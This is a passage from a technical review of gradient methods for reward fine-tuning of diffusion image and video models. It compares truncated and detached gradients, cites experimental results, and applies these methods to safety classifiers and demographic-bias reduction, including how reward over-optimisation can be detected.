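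Weighting makes the updates vary more. On a 50-step chain, the first sampling step's term would enter one update in 50, multiplied by 50. If that term has already exploded, the weight makes those updates even larger. AlignProp may well be more stable because it leaves the weights out.

Reweighting cannot correct ReFL's gradient in this way, because ReFL never selects steps outside its late range and so has no terms from them to scale up. Its estimate of the endpoint also adds a separate error.

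### Three experiments that disagree

None of the experiments compared here used a safety objective. Clark et al. and Prabhudesai et al. varied $K$ while optimizing the human-preference score HPSv2. Clark et al. also did so with an aesthetic score, as did Ren et al. All three groups fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.4 or 1.5.

| Experiment | Reward | Learning rate | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clark and colleagues | HPSv2 | 0.0002 | $K=5$ best, $K=1$ close behind, full chain worst |
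| Clark and colleagues | Aesthetic | 0.0004 | Reward falls as $K$ rises above 10 |
| Prabhudesai and colleagues | HPSv2 | 0.001 | Random $K$ best, then $K=10$, then $K=1$ |
| Ren and colleagues | Aesthetic | 0.0005 | The smaller $K$ is, the worse the collapse |

In the first of these experiments, the score was 0.3467 with one step, 0.3500 with five, 0.3431 with ten, 0.3116 with 30 and 0.3033 with the full chain. ReFL reached 0.3427 and DRaFT-LV 0.3536. Clark and colleagues recommend $K=1$ as the best trade-off between reward and computation, although it did not give the highest reward. Prabhudesai and colleagues report HPSv2 on a scale ten times as large. They got 2.91 with one step, 3.14 with ten and 3.30 with a random number of steps, but their full-chain training collapsed.

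The papers report very different gains from training through only the last step. On a common 100-point scale, it added 7.7 points for Clark and colleagues, about 1.7 for Prabhudesai and colleagues, and 1.6 for Ren and colleagues, who ran it as a stripped-down version of their own method. Training length and test prompts differed, so these gains are only roughly comparable, but a gap this wide suggests that the training set-up matters at least as much as $K$. Each team was also introducing its own method, which performed best in its paper.

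Different learning rates could explain part of the disagreement about the full chain. Clark and colleagues trained through all 50 steps with clipping and a learning rate one-fifth of AlignProp's, and their run still raised the reward. All three teams used versions of Adam, which rescales each update by the recent size of the gradients, so the learning rate largely determines how far the model moves, even when gradients are huge.

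It explains much less of the conflict over short cuts. The two aesthetic experiments used the same base model, nearly the same learning rate and 50 sampling steps, yet gave opposite results. Clark and colleagues clipped their gradients and Ren and colleagues list no clipping, but Clark and colleagues found that clipping made almost no difference to one-step training. Differences in prompts, training length or code could still be the cause. None of the three papers varied $K$ and the learning rate together, which would be the obvious way to find out.

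"Collapse" refers to different failures in different papers. Prabhudesai and colleagues used it to mean that the model produced the same image for every prompt. In the aesthetic runs of Clark and colleagues, the model ended up producing near-copies of one high-reward picture, which is mode collapse through over-optimisation. Ren and colleagues describe images that degenerate into pure noise while the training reward falls. Over-optimisation would raise that reward, so their runs more likely failed through unstable updates. Training with a short gradient that learns quickly could lead to over-optimisation or instability sooner, depending on the step size and on when training stops.

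Ren and colleagues built their Recursive Likelihood Ratio method to restore the missing gradient terms. It differentiates the last step exactly and estimates the gradients of the other steps from random perturbations. It scored 29.22 on HPSv2, compared with 23.66 for the last step alone and 22.08 for the untrained model. This is decent evidence that the early steps contain something useful for the reward, but weaker evidence that bias caused the collapse, because the method also changes the variance and the training signal.

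### One to four steps on a video model

*Diffusion-DRF* compares small values of $K$ more cleanly. It fine-tuned Wan2.1-1.3B, a text-to-video model, on a 25-step chain with a learning rate of 0.00001. A frozen vision-language model provided the reward by answering questions about each video's physics, visual quality and match to its prompt, but not about its safety.

The overall score on the VBench-2.0 benchmark was 53.16 for $K=1$, 54.36 for $K=2$, 55.05 for $K=3$ and 55.38 for $K=4$. The untrained model scored 52.99, and three repeats of the $K=4$ run had a standard deviation of 0.26. One-step training therefore produced no overall gain distinguishable from chance, but it raised the physics score from 48.40 to 54.99 and lowered the common sense score from 55.52 to 52.93. Most of the overall improvement came with the second and third steps, and the fourth added little more than the variation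 between runs.

Even with checkpointing, peak memory rose from 56 GB with one step to 75 GB with four, or 6 to 7 GB for each extra step. The starting figure is large because truncation doesn't reduce the memory needed for components such as the models themselves, the video decoder and the reward model. At $K=2$, replacing the original decoder with a lighter one cut the peak from 81 GB to 63 GB, almost as large a reduction as going from four steps to one.

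Clark and colleagues got their highest fixed-$K$ HPSv2 score at five steps, so these results fit their scores better than the slogan "one step is best" would suggest. But the video experiment stopped at $K=4$, so it can't show where a longer gradient begins to do harm. The $K=4$ model still collapsed when training continued beyond about 3,000 updates.

### Late steps and reward hacking

Shen, Li and colleagues (2025) raise a different objection to truncation in *Directly Aligning the Full Diffusion Trajectory with Fine-Grained Human Preference*. They argue that training only the end of the chain leads the model to overfit the reward. Late steps control colour and texture, where reward models have known biases. HPSv2 gives higher scores to reddish images, PickScore to purple ones and ImageReward to overexposed ones. A late-step gradient can therefore raise the score by tinting an image without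 otherwise improving it.

Their alternative, Direct-Align, can train any step without a long backward pass. It adds a known noise sample to a clean image to place it at a chosen point in the chain. The network removes a small share of that noise, and the method subtracts the rest exactly, because the sample is known. The recovered image stays sharp even when the starting state is 95% noise, so the reward model can score it properly. ReFL's endpoint estimate is unreliable that early in the chain.

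The full method, SRPO, also changes the reward. It scores each image twice, once with words for a desired quality added to the prompt and once with words for an undesired one, and trains on the difference. A bias that affects both scores equally, such as higher scores for redder images, cancels out.

Shen, Li and colleagues tested these methods on FLUX.1-dev with a version of HPSv2 as the reward. Human raters judged images from 500 prompts, and the last two columns give the percentage they rated excellent.

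| Model | HPSv2.1 | Realism | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.289 | 8.2% | 5.3% |
| ReFL | 0.298 | 5.5% | 3.1% |
| DRaFT-LV | 0.296 | 8.3% | 4.7% |
| Direct-Align | 0.294 | 5.9% | 3.9% |
| SRPO | 0.289 | 38.9% | 29.4% |

ReFL raised the score but made the pictures worse, which is a sign of reward hacking. However, the table doesn't support the idea that training on late steps is the main cause. DRaFT-LV trains on only the last step, and its ratings barely changed. Direct-Align reaches the early steps and did slightly worse. Ratings improved substantially only when the reward changed too. Shen, Li and colleagues report that hacking occurs mostly at the steps that set fine detail, so the choice of step may contribute, but correcting the reward seems to have mattered far more.

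Scoring outputs with a second reward model is an easy way to check for reward hacking. When Clark and colleagues trained through the last step on PickScore, the HPSv2 score rose less than a quarter as much as when they trained on HPSv2. This doesn't prove hacking, because the two models measure somewhat different things. A safety trainer could run the same check with a second detector not used in training.

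### What a late-step gradient could change in an unsafe image

Suppose the reward is a classifier for nudity or violence and the gradient covers the last four of 25 steps. 84% of the chain has run before gradient recording starts. By then, the number of people, their poses and any large object such as a weapon are probably settled, judging by the layout measurements of Yu and Lu and the cat experiment of Mazur and colleagues. The last four steps can still change colour, texture and small details, such as the redness of blood, the texture of bare skin, a small symbol, or perhaps the features that make a face recognisable.

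The gradient therefore shows how to retouch a nearly finished picture to lower the classifier's score. That may be enough to remove a hateful logo in the corner, but it probably isn't enough to change a sexual pose, and the easiest way to lower the score might be to mislead the classifier, as the cat-like textures did. This is an inference from work on layout and object removal, since none of the experiments above compared values of $K$ on a safety classifier.

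The update may still affect steps the gradient didn't pass through, because all the steps share parameters. Clark and colleagues tested this by training an adapter through the last few steps and then switching it on for only part of the chain. The images changed substantially only when the adapter was active for at least the last 10 to 20 of the 50 steps, and using it early in the chain also had an effect. Training can also change the content of images. After training with DRaFT-LV on a mix of preference rewards, the model almost always drew "a raccoon washing dishes" correctly, while the original model did so less than half the time.

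Clark and colleagues also ran a small safety test, fine-tuning the model against a classifier for sexual content with the prompt "swimsuit". Before training, the model mostly generated people wearing swimsuits. Afterwards, it generated swimsuits laid flat. Removing the person changes the image's composition, not just its details. However, the description of the test doesn't include the value of $K$, and the test covers only one ambiguous prompt with no adversarial wording, so we can't conclude from it what a late-step gradient achieves.

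Repeating the adapter experiment with a safety classifier would be a closer test. The trainer would fine-tune with $K=1$ or $K=4$, then generate images from the same unsafe prompts with the adapter active only early, only late, or throughout. If the unsafe content disappears with the adapter active only early, fine-tuning has changed how the model composes the image. If it disappears only when the adapter runs late, the model still composes the unsafe image and removes the unsafe content near the end.

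## Training many steps without linking their gradients

The detached gradient is a compromise between truncation and the full-chain gradient. The trainer can choose steps anywhere in the chain, and early steps contribute their own gradient terms that aren't multiplied by a long product of Jacobians.

Wu, Hao and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Reward Supervisions for Tuning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, introduced this approach for image models under the name DRTune. With $\mathrm{sg}$ for the stop-gradient, each sampling step becomes

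$$x_{t-1}=a_t\,x_t-b_t\,\epsilon_\theta(\mathrm{sg}(x_t),t)+\sigma_t w_t .$$

The only path left from one state to the next is multiplication by $a_t$, so the training gradient is

$$-g\sum_{t\in A}a_1\cdots a_{t-1}\,b_t\,\frac{\partial\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)}{\partial\theta},$$

where $A$ is the set of active steps, the ones the trainer has chosen to differentiate. Training can't make these factors explode, because $a_t$ and $b_t$ don't depend on the network. DRTune spaces its active steps equally from a random start. On a 50-step chain with five active steps, one update might train steps 3, 13, 23, 33 and 43. Like ReFL, it stops sampling at a random late step and scores an endpoint estimate.

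### What the early terms added

Wu and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 on seven rewards and gave every method two hours on four GPUs. DRTune got the best score on all seven, mostly by small margins. The exception was a reward for mirror symmetry, measured as the difference between an image and its reflection. DRTune reduced this difference to 0.055, while the next best method, DRaFT-10, reached 0.725. Symmetry depends on the layout of the whole picture, so this is good evidence that detached terms can change what the early steps do.

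They also compared full-chain training with and without the stop-gradient, and only training with it improved the reward. Without it, the norm of the exact gradient rose steeply once about 15 steps were active. When they added the stop-gradient to AlignProp, which already trains a random stretch of the chain, it needed roughly half as many updates to reach a similar reward.

One of the seven rewards was a version of AlignProp's book-removal test, in which training lowered an object detector's highest score for any book in the image. The final score was 0.0001 for DRTune, 0.0021 for ReFL and 0.1024 for DRaFT-LV. ReFL trained only late steps, so reaching a low score didn't require training early ones. The final scores came from the same detector used in training, and the test included no adversarial prompts, so the result doesn't show whether the change was robust or superficial.

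Training the early steps doesn't prevent reward hacking either. Wu and colleagues stopped training early to avoid it. Liu, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Long-Text Alignment for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, used DRTune's gradient and still got images with similar patterns whatever the prompt. They traced this to the reward, because the preference models they studied compute the score as a dot product between an image vector and a prompt vector. The prompt vectors all share a large common component, which pushes every image in the same direction. Reducing that component's weight to 0.3 improved text alignment and kept image quality fairly stable.

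The same problem could be worse with a nudity classifier, which usually doesn't take the prompt as input. None of its gradient then depends on the text, so the trainer needs something else, such as a reference penalty, to keep images faithful to their prompts.

### Scoring every step separately

DRTune leaves a path through $a_t x_t$, which carries the final score back to early steps. Tan, Weng and colleagues (2026), in *EasyTune*, cut that path too. Their method applies the stop-gradient to the whole state, scores the output of each step on its own, and updates the model before moving on. The gradient for step $t$ is

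$$\frac{\partial R(x_{t-1})}{\partial x_{t-1}}\,D_t ,$$

with $R$ a reward that can judge an unfinished sample. Memory stays constant because the software discards each step's activations before the next step. The objective has changed, though. EasyTune raises the reward of the intermediate states, which need not be the best way to raise the reward of the finished output.

Tan and colleagues tested EasyTune on models that generate human movement from text. Their main measure was how often a retrieval model ranked the right description first for a generated motion. The original model scored 0.481, full-chain training 0.528, training through the last ten of 50 steps 0.565, and EasyTune 0.581. Peak memory was 37 GB for the full chain and 22 GB for EasyTune. The reward was also a retrieval model, so this measure is close to the training objective. However, human raters also preferred EasyTune's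 motions to the original model's.

In these models the gradients vanished instead of exploding, and Tan and colleagues attribute the full chain's weaker result to this. That can't be the whole explanation, because if the early terms were negligible, the full chain should have done about as well as the last ten steps, and it did clearly worse. Their test of individual steps is more informative, and it shows that training the early steps helped more than training the late ones in this setting. With EasyTune, training only the first 20 steps scored 0.567, only the last 20 scored 0.546, and all 50 scored 0.581.

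Applying the method to images requires a way to score noisy images. *MotionRFT* (2026), which extends EasyTune, notes that noisy images are harder to interpret than noisy motions, and that image rewards mostly apply to finished outputs. A safety trainer could score an estimate of the finished image at each step, or train a detector on the network's early activations, as Wukong does. Either approach would add its own errors to the gradient.

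### Two leaps across the chain

LeapAlign returns to judging the finished image, and puts back a little of the connection between steps that DRTune removed. Liang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LeapAlign*, first run a flow model's sampler from noise to image without differentiating through the whole chain. Time runs from 1 at pure noise to 0 at the image. They pick two random times $k>m$ and cross the chain again in two leaps, each using a single velocity:

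$$\hat x_m=x_k-(k-m)\,v_\theta(x_k,k),\qquad \hat x_0=x_m-m\,v_\theta(x_m,m).$$

The leaps land near the real states $x_m$ and $x_0$, but not exactly on them. A connector corrects the difference by replacing $\hat x_m$ with

$$\hat x_m+\mathrm{sg}(x_m-\hat x_m),$$

and likewise at the end. The value is now exactly $x_m$, while the gradient still flows through $\hat x_m$. The reward model can therefore score the real image, even though the backward pass crosses only two network evaluations.

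Part of the first leap's gradient passes through the network at the second leap. Liang and colleagues multiply this part by a factor $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. They also give less weight to samples whose leaps land far from the real states.

On FLUX.1-dev, a 12-billion-parameter flow model, LeapAlign had an HPSv2.1 score of 0.4092 with $\alpha=0.3$, which was better than with $\alpha=0$ or $\alpha=1$. But it still scored 0.4064 with $\alpha=0$, compared with 0.3882 for DRTune in the same experiments, so nearly nine tenths of its lead over DRTune came from parts of the design other than $\alpha$.

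### A single formula for these methods

Wang and colleagues put these methods into a common framework, FlowBP. It runs the sampler once without recording activations and saves every state and velocity. It then recomputes the velocities of the active steps with gradients switched on and reuses the saved values everywhere else. Adding up the Euler steps again gives

$$x_0=x_T-\sum_{t=1}^{T}h_t\,\tilde v_t,$$

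where $\tilde v_t$ is $v_\theta(\mathrm{sg}(x_t),t)$ for an active step and the saved velocity, treated as a constant, for any other. The sum reproduces the sampled image exactly, so no connector is needed. Wang and colleagues call this endpoint reconstruction. If $V_t=\partial v_\theta(x_t,t)/\partial\theta$ with the input held fixed, differentiating the sum gives $-\sum_{t\in A}h_tV_t$, which has no Jacobians between steps.

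A link can be added by splitting the chain at an active step $m$. The earlier part rebuilds $x_m$ in the same way, so

$$\frac{dx_m}{d\theta}=-\sum_{t\in A,\,t>m}h_tV_t .$$

At step $m$ the network receives $\alpha x_m+(1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{sg}(x_m)$. This has the value $x_m$, but lets through only a fraction $\alpha$ of the gradient. The chain rule for the later part is then

$$\frac{dx_0}{d\theta}=\frac{dx_m}{d\theta}-\sum_{t\in A,\,t\le m}h_tV_t-\alpha h_m\frac{\partial v_\theta}{\partial x_m}\frac{dx_m}{d\theta}.$$

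Substituting the first expression into the second, and writing $w_t$ for the weights so that other choices than $h_t$ are possible, gives the unified gradient:

$$\frac{dx_0}{d\theta}=-\sum_{t\in A}w_tV_t+\alpha\,w_m\frac{\partial v_\theta}{\partial x_m}\sum_{t\in A,\,t>m}w_tV_t .$$

Multiplying by $g$ gives the gradient of the loss. The first sum trains each active step directly. The second term is the optional link, which contains one Jacobian no matter how long the chain is.

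The trainer makes four choices in the formula: what input the reward model receives, which steps are active, how much each step counts, and how strongly the two parts are linked. The table lists these choices for each method, with the values of $\alpha$ that Wang and colleagues used on FLUX.1-dev.

| Method | Reward model sees | Active steps | Weights | $\alpha$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReFL | Endpoint estimate | One late step | Length of the jump to the end | No link |
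| DRaFT-LV | Finished image and re-noised copies | The last step | Size of that step | No link |
| DRTune | Endpoint estimate | Equally spaced, plus the stopping step | Step sizes and the final jump | No link |
| LeapAlign | Finished image | Two | Lengths of the leaps | 0.3 |
| FlowBP-Sparse | Finished image | Three, mostly late | Step sizes | No link |
| FlowBP-Bridge | Finished image | Five, mostly late | Step sizes | 0.1 |
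| FlowBP-Lagrange | Finished image | A few in each leap | Polynomial fit | 0.1 |

FlowBP-Sparse is the plain sum of direct terms, and FlowBP-Bridge adds the link. FlowBP-Lagrange keeps LeapAlign's two leaps and connectors but makes each leap more accurate by fitting a polynomial to the velocities at several points along it and integrating that polynomial, much as Simpson's rule does. With one point per leap, FlowBP-Lagrange is the same as LeapAlign.

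In the earlier one-dimensional example, each of the 25 steps has size 0.04 and $J=1.4$, so $\partial v_\theta/\partial x=-10$, and the full chain multiplies the first step's term by about 3,200. FlowBP-Bridge's link multiplies the terms before the split by 1.4 at $\alpha=1$ (a full link) and by 1.04 at $\alpha=0.1$. LeapAlign's link amplifies the gradient more because its weight is the length of a whole leap. With the split halfway, it multiplies the first leap's term by 6 at $\alpha=1$ and by 2.5 at $\alpha=0.3$.

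### What four active steps cost

In the running example, generating the image takes 25 units of compute, re-running four active steps adds 4, and the backward pass through them adds 8, for a total of 37. Storing the activations of all four steps at once takes 40 GB. Because the steps' gradients aren't linked, the software can instead compute the reward gradient at the finished image first, then re-run and differentiate the active steps one at a time. This takes only 10 GB and no extra compute.

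This takes the same compute and memory as DRaFT-4 with checkpointing, but the four steps can be anywhere in the chain. Training all 25 steps with EasyTune would take 75 units and 10 GB, plus 25 evaluations of the judge instead of one. For image models, those evaluations could take a lot of compute, since each may also need the decoder.

### Results on FLUX.1-dev

Wang and colleagues trained models with all seven methods on HPSv2.1, using 25-step chains and 300 updates. They also tested the models on GenEval, a benchmark that checks whether images show the right objects in the right numbers, colours and positions. Its attribute-binding score measures whether each object has the attribute the prompt assigned to it.

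| Model | HPSv2.1 | GenEval overall | Attribute binding | Position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.3016 | 63.25 | 40.25 | 17.75 |
| ReFL | 0.3930 | 65.94 | 47.75 | 22.25 |
| DRaFT-LV | 0.3900 | 68.31 | 50.00 | 23.25 |
| DRTune | 0.3920 | 66.78 | 51.50 | 20.75 |
| LeapAlign | 0.4063 | 67.44 | 49.50 | 22.25 |
| FlowBP-Sparse | 0.4081 | 68.19 | 52.25 | 22.00 |
| FlowBP-Bridge | 0.4119 | 68.75 | 55.50 | 27.25 |
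| FlowBP-Lagrange | 0.4134 | 69.88 | 60.00 | 23.75 |

The small differences in HPSv2.1 could be due to chance, since Wang and colleagues list only one random seed. An experiment in the LeapAlign paper gives a rough idea of how much runs can vary. The loss there stops rewarding an image once its score passes a threshold, and Liang and colleagues tried thresholds of 0.55, 0.75 and 0.95. The average scores ended at 0.4092, 0.4091 and 0.4023, so few images can have reached even 0.55, and the three runs should have been nearly identical. Their spread is nevertheless about as large as the gap between LeapAlign and FlowBP-Lagrange in the table. The gain in attribute binding, from 40.25 to 60.00, is much harder to attribute to chance.

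The most consistent finding is that results improve when the reward model scores the real sample instead of an estimate. Wang and colleagues made this change to ReFL and DRTune through endpoint reconstruction and left the rest unchanged. ReFL's HPSv2.1 score rose from 0.3930 to 0.3993 and DRTune's from 0.3920 to 0.4004. Both methods also improved on the other four preference and quality measures. Scoring the real sample would probably also help a safety classifier trained on clean images, because an endpoint estimate can be blurred or contain artefacts.

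A moderate link beat both no link and a full link in FlowBP-Bridge on FLUX.1-dev, as it had in LeapAlign. Liang and colleagues found that the full link increased the gradient norm and lowered the score. But the best link strength seems to depend on the model. For FLUX.2-Klein-base, a 9-billion-parameter model, Wang and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 1, which is a full link.

All these rewards measure human preference, but automatic evaluators produced every score, and their scores may not match human ratings. When Shen, Li and colleagues tested ReFL on this same model, it had a higher HPSv2.1 score but worse human ratings. The baselines also didn't include full backpropagation, so the table can't be used to compare any of the shortcuts with the exact gradient on FLUX.1-dev, only with each other.

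### How often the early steps are active

A method that can train early steps may rarely do so. FlowBP-Sparse and FlowBP-Bridge choose their active steps at random, and on FLUX.1-dev the probability of choosing step $t$ is proportional to $(26-t)^4$. The last sampling step ($t=1$) is therefore 390,625 times as likely to be drawn as the first ($t=25$). The first five steps together get about 0.05% of the draws, and the first twelve get less than 3%. With three active steps per chain, about one chain in 700 trains any of its first five steps.

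In safety training, these settings would make FlowBP-Sparse train almost entirely on late steps. If the unsafe content forms in the early steps, a trainer would want to sample the steps more evenly. Wang and colleagues favored late steps less strongly when they used FlowBP-Sparse on their other two models, where the first five steps get 1% of the draws. They also scale up the active terms to compensate for the omitted steps, but they scale every term by the same factor, so the early steps stay underrepresented.

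FlowBP-Lagrange reaches further back, with its first leap starting on average about a quarter of the way through denoising. This earlier start might help explain its lead in attribute binding, though FlowBP-Lagrange differs from the other two variants in other ways too. Liang and colleagues directly tested the effect of reaching further back. They trained LeapAlign on GenEval-style prompts, drawing the two times either from the whole chain or only from its later half, and got better GenEval scores with the whole chain.

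In Wang and colleagues' table, however, DRaFT-LV trains only the last step and still beats both DRTune and LeapAlign on GenEval overall. Their training prompts came from a general preference dataset, which may explain the difference. Early-step gradients seem to help most when the reward and the prompts test composition. By the same reasoning, a safety run would need prompts on which the original model composes unsafe images, or the early-step gradients would have little to correct.

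### An error to monitor

LeapAlign has a failure that the trainer can watch for. Its reward gradient comes from the real image $x_0$, but travels back along a path that ends at $\hat x_0$. The distance between them,

$$d_0=\|x_0-\hat x_0\|,$$

is the endpoint error. It grows when one velocity has to cover a long, curved part of the chain. The connector hides the error from the reward model, which still receives a normal image, so the reward alone gives no early warning.

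Wang and colleagues plotted the reward and $d_0$ during a LeapAlign run and saw the reward collapse while $d_0$ spiked, even though LeapAlign gives less weight to samples with large errors. FlowBP-Lagrange kept the error smaller, and its reward stayed stable. The timing doesn't prove that the error caused the collapse, but a gradient computed at one image and applied to a path ending at another is a plausible cause.

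Logging $d_0$ adds almost no computation, because LeapAlign already computes both images. The error at the split, $\|x_m-\hat x_m\|$, is just as easy to log. If either error rises suddenly, the trainer can pause, shorten the leaps or return to an earlier checkpoint. With endpoint reconstruction both errors should be zero apart from rounding, so a larger value points to a programming mistake. The gradient can still be inexact when the error is small, as in FlowBP-Sparse, which reproduces the image perfectly but leaves out every Jacobian between steps.

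## Reducing demographic bias with an adjusted gradient

Most of the experiments so far optimised aesthetic or preference scores. Shen and colleagues used a detached gradient for a safety-relevant goal, a balanced mix of people in pictures of occupations. When a prompt asks for the face of an electrical and electronics repairer, Stable Diffusion 1.5 mostly generates white men. The researchers wanted such prompts to produce equal numbers of men and women, and equal numbers of people from four racial groups.

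### Giving each image a target

The batch loss described earlier, which Shen and colleagues call the distributional alignment loss, gives each image its own target class. Pushing every face towards a classifier score of 50% male would also balance the average, but probably by making the faces androgynous.

A classifier first assigns image $i$ a vector of class probabilities $p^{(i)}$. The method then draws $N$ random target classes $u^{(1)},\dots,u^{(N)}$ from the desired distribution, one for each image in the batch. Optimal transport finds the matching $\sigma$ of images to targets with the smallest total distance:

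$$\sigma^*=\arg\min_\sigma\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big|p^{(i)}-u^{(\sigma_i)}\big|_2 .$$

Averaging over the possible draws gives the probability that each image receives each class. The most probable class becomes the target $y^{(i)}$, and its probability becomes the confidence $c^{(i)}$. The loss ignores images whose confidence is below a threshold $C$:

$$\mathcal L_{\text{align}}=-\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf 1\big[c^{(i)}\ge C\big]\,\log p^{(i)}_{y^{(i)}} .$$

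With two classes, the optimal matching always gives the male targets to the images with the highest classifier probability of being male. In a batch of four images with a target of half men and half women, four random targets include at least one man with probability 15/16, so the most male-looking image gets a male target 94% of the time. The table shows the result for all four images at $C=0.8$.

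| Image | Classifier's probability of "male" | Chance of a male target | Target | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.98 | 0.94 | Male | 0.02 |
| B | 0.95 | 0.69 | Too uncertain | None |
| C | 0.90 | 0.31 | Too uncertain | None |
| D | 0.70 | 0.06 | Female | 1.20 |

All four images look male. The loss pushes D, which needs the smallest change, towards female and leaves B and C alone.

The gender experiment used batches of 24 images. By the same calculation, the ten most male-looking images get male targets, the ten least male-looking get female targets, and the loss skips the other four. If the batch contains 20 men and 4 women, the loss pushes six of the men towards looking female.

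### Preserving the rest of the picture

The full loss adds two weighted terms that limit other changes, one for the whole image and one for the face.

The image term acts as a reference penalty on finished images. It compares each picture with the one that the original model generates from the same prompt and noise, measuring their similarity with two feature networks, CLIP and DINO. Its weight depends on whether the picture needs to change. In the gender experiment, the weight was 8 if the original picture already matched its target. Otherwise it was 1.6 outside the face and 0.32 on the face.

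The face term keeps faces realistic by penalising their distance from the most similar face in a collection of real photographs.

### Diagnosing the exact gradient

Shen and colleagues write the full-trajectory gradient of the finished latent $z_0$ as

$$\frac{dz_0}{d\theta}=-\sum_{t=1}^{T}A_tB_t\frac{\partial\epsilon^{(t)}}{\partial\theta},$$

where $\epsilon^{(t)}$ is the network's noise prediction at step $t$ and

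$$A_t=\frac{\beta_t}{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t(1-\bar\alpha_t)}},\qquad B_t=\prod_{s=1}^{t-1}\Big(I-\frac{\beta_s}{\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_s}}\frac{\partial\epsilon^{(s)}}{\partial z_s}\Big).$$

The noise schedule fixes the number $A_t$, and $B_t$ is the product of Jacobians from later steps. The measured size and variance of the terms in this sum both exploded towards the start of sampling, but neither did when $B_t$ was removed.

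Their adjusted gradient sets $B_t$ to the identity and $A_t$ to 1:

$$\Big(\frac{dz_0}{d\theta}\Big)_{\text{adjusted}}=-\sum_{t=1}^{T}\frac{\partial\epsilon^{(t)}}{\partial\theta}.$$

Replacing $B_t$ requires a stop-gradient on the network's input, the same one that DRTune used the following year. DRTune keeps the schedule's weights, whereas setting $A_t=1$ gives every step equal weight. In the earlier one-dimensional example with $J=1.4$, the first five of 25 steps supply 81% of the exact gradient and 20% of the adjusted one.

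In a training test with the exact gradient, the loss had not fallen after 1,000 iterations. Removing $B_t$ was enough to make it fall, and setting $A_t=1$ as well made training more stable. This is good evidence that the product of Jacobians caused the failure.

However, the test trained a soft prompt, a few learned vectors that take the place of words, to reproduce one fixed image, so it didn't measure bias. The exact gradient failed on a loss that included only the image term of the fairness objective, not the distributional alignment loss. The comparison also left out truncated gradients. The fairness results show that the adjusted gradient can reduce bias, but not that a truncated gradient would have failed.

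### How far the bias fell

For the main experiments, Shen and colleagues trained a low-rank adapter on the text encoder, the network that turns the prompt into vectors for the U-Net. They used 1,000 occupations for training and 50 others for testing, all in the template "a photo of the face of a {occupation}, a person". They sampled in about 20 steps, varying the exact number at random so the model would not overfit to one schedule. The gender run took 10,000 updates, or about 48 hours on eight A100 GPUs.

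They measured bias as the average gap between the shares of any two groups:

$$\text{bias}=\frac{2}{K(K-1)}\sum_{i<j}\big|\text{freq}(i)-\text{freq}(j)\big| .$$

For gender ($K=2$), a score of 0 means an equal split and 1 means that everyone looks the same gender. For four racial groups, the maximum is 0.5. The counts come from classifiers trained separately for the evaluation.

| Training target | Gender bias | Racial bias |
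|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.67 | 0.42 |
| Gender | 0.23 | 0.44 |
| Race | 0.74 | 0.12 |
| Gender and race together | 0.16 | 0.09 |

The original score of 0.67 corresponds to a split of about five to one, and 0.16 to a split of 58 to 42. The best competing method tested reduced gender bias only to 0.47. Images matched their prompts as well as before, based on CLIP scores.

The training balanced only the attributes it targeted. Training on race alone slightly increased gender bias, and training on gender and race together cut the share of older people from 20.2% to 14.7%. Adding a target of 25% older people raised the share to 24.8%. The share also became more even across occupations, with its standard deviation falling from 26 to 9 percentage points.

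They then tried prompts unlike those used in training. The untemplated prompts were 40 real captions, such as "A philosopher reading. Oil painting." In pictures of groups, every face counts toward the scores.

| Test prompts | Gender bias | Racial bias |
|---|---|---|
| Template, new occupations | 0.67 → 0.16 | 0.42 → 0.09 |
| Untemplated | 0.60 → 0.32 | 0.39 → 0.30 |
| Two people | 0.43 → 0.18 | 0.45 → 0.15 |
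| Three people | 0.42 → 0.16 | 0.44 → 0.19 |

The change carried over well to prompts for pictures of several people, which closely resembled the template. It carried over much less well to freely worded prompts, where racial bias fell by 23%, compared with 79% on the template. The change was therefore partly robust.

Training on a wider range of prompts seems to help reduce bias. Racial bias on new sports prompts fell from 0.38 to 0.11 after training on a mixture that included sports, personal descriptions and captions with varied styles. But the model trained on this mixture seemed more likely to generate faces that blended male and female features.

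### Lower bias scores, same-looking faces

The experiments so far trained the text encoder. Shen and colleagues also used the adjusted gradient to reduce gender bias by training other parts of the model. The last column is the CLIP similarity between the new images and the original model's images from the same noise.

| Trained part | Gender bias | Similarity to original |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.67 | |
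| Five soft-prompt vectors | 0.24 | 0.70 |
| Text encoder | 0.23 | 0.77 |
| U-Net | 0.22 | 0.90 |
| Text encoder and U-Net | 0.17 | 0.80 |

By these numbers, the U-Net is the best single part to train, because it reduces bias about as much as the others while changing the images least. But this is the case mentioned earlier, in which the lead author judged from the images that the model had learned to mislead the gender classifier. Skin texture sometimes got worse too. The high similarity score may partly reflect this failure, since a face can fool the classifier without changing much.

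This change is superficial, and it happened even though the gradient reached every sampling step. The result depended on which component was trained as well as on the gradient. The U-Net draws the image, so training can teach it small pixel patterns that the classifier associates with one gender. The text encoder can affect the image only by changing the representation of the prompt that the U-Net receives. Shen and colleagues therefore recommend training the prompt or the text encoder.

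It also weakens one of the checks suggested earlier, scoring the images with a second detector. The bias score of 0.22 already came from a classifier not used in training. Two classifiers that learned from similar photographs may make the same mistakes, so people still need to look at the images.

### Later tests and alternatives

The method is still a common baseline for Stable Diffusion 1.5, but papers on newer methods report better balance with less computation. *LightFair* (2025) tested it on six occupations and found that gender bias fell from 0.73 to 0.38 and racial bias from 0.54 to 0.20. Thirty people rated the fairness of the method's images at 3.2 out of 5, compared with 1.9 for the original model. The raters didn't agree closely with one another, but their scores suggest that the improvement was visible to people as well as classifiers.

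*LightFair* also trains only the text encoder, but without backpropagating through the sampler. It moves the vector for a neutral prompt such as "doctor" until it is equally far from each group's average image vector. This reduced the two biases to 0.30 and 0.18, and a training iteration took 2.4 seconds instead of 14.4.

The sampler uses the original text encoder for the first quarter of the chain, then switches to the retrained one. Switching much later left gender bias about as high as with no retraining, because the relevant features had already formed. A gradient through only the last few steps would probably miss much of what determines a person's apparent gender.

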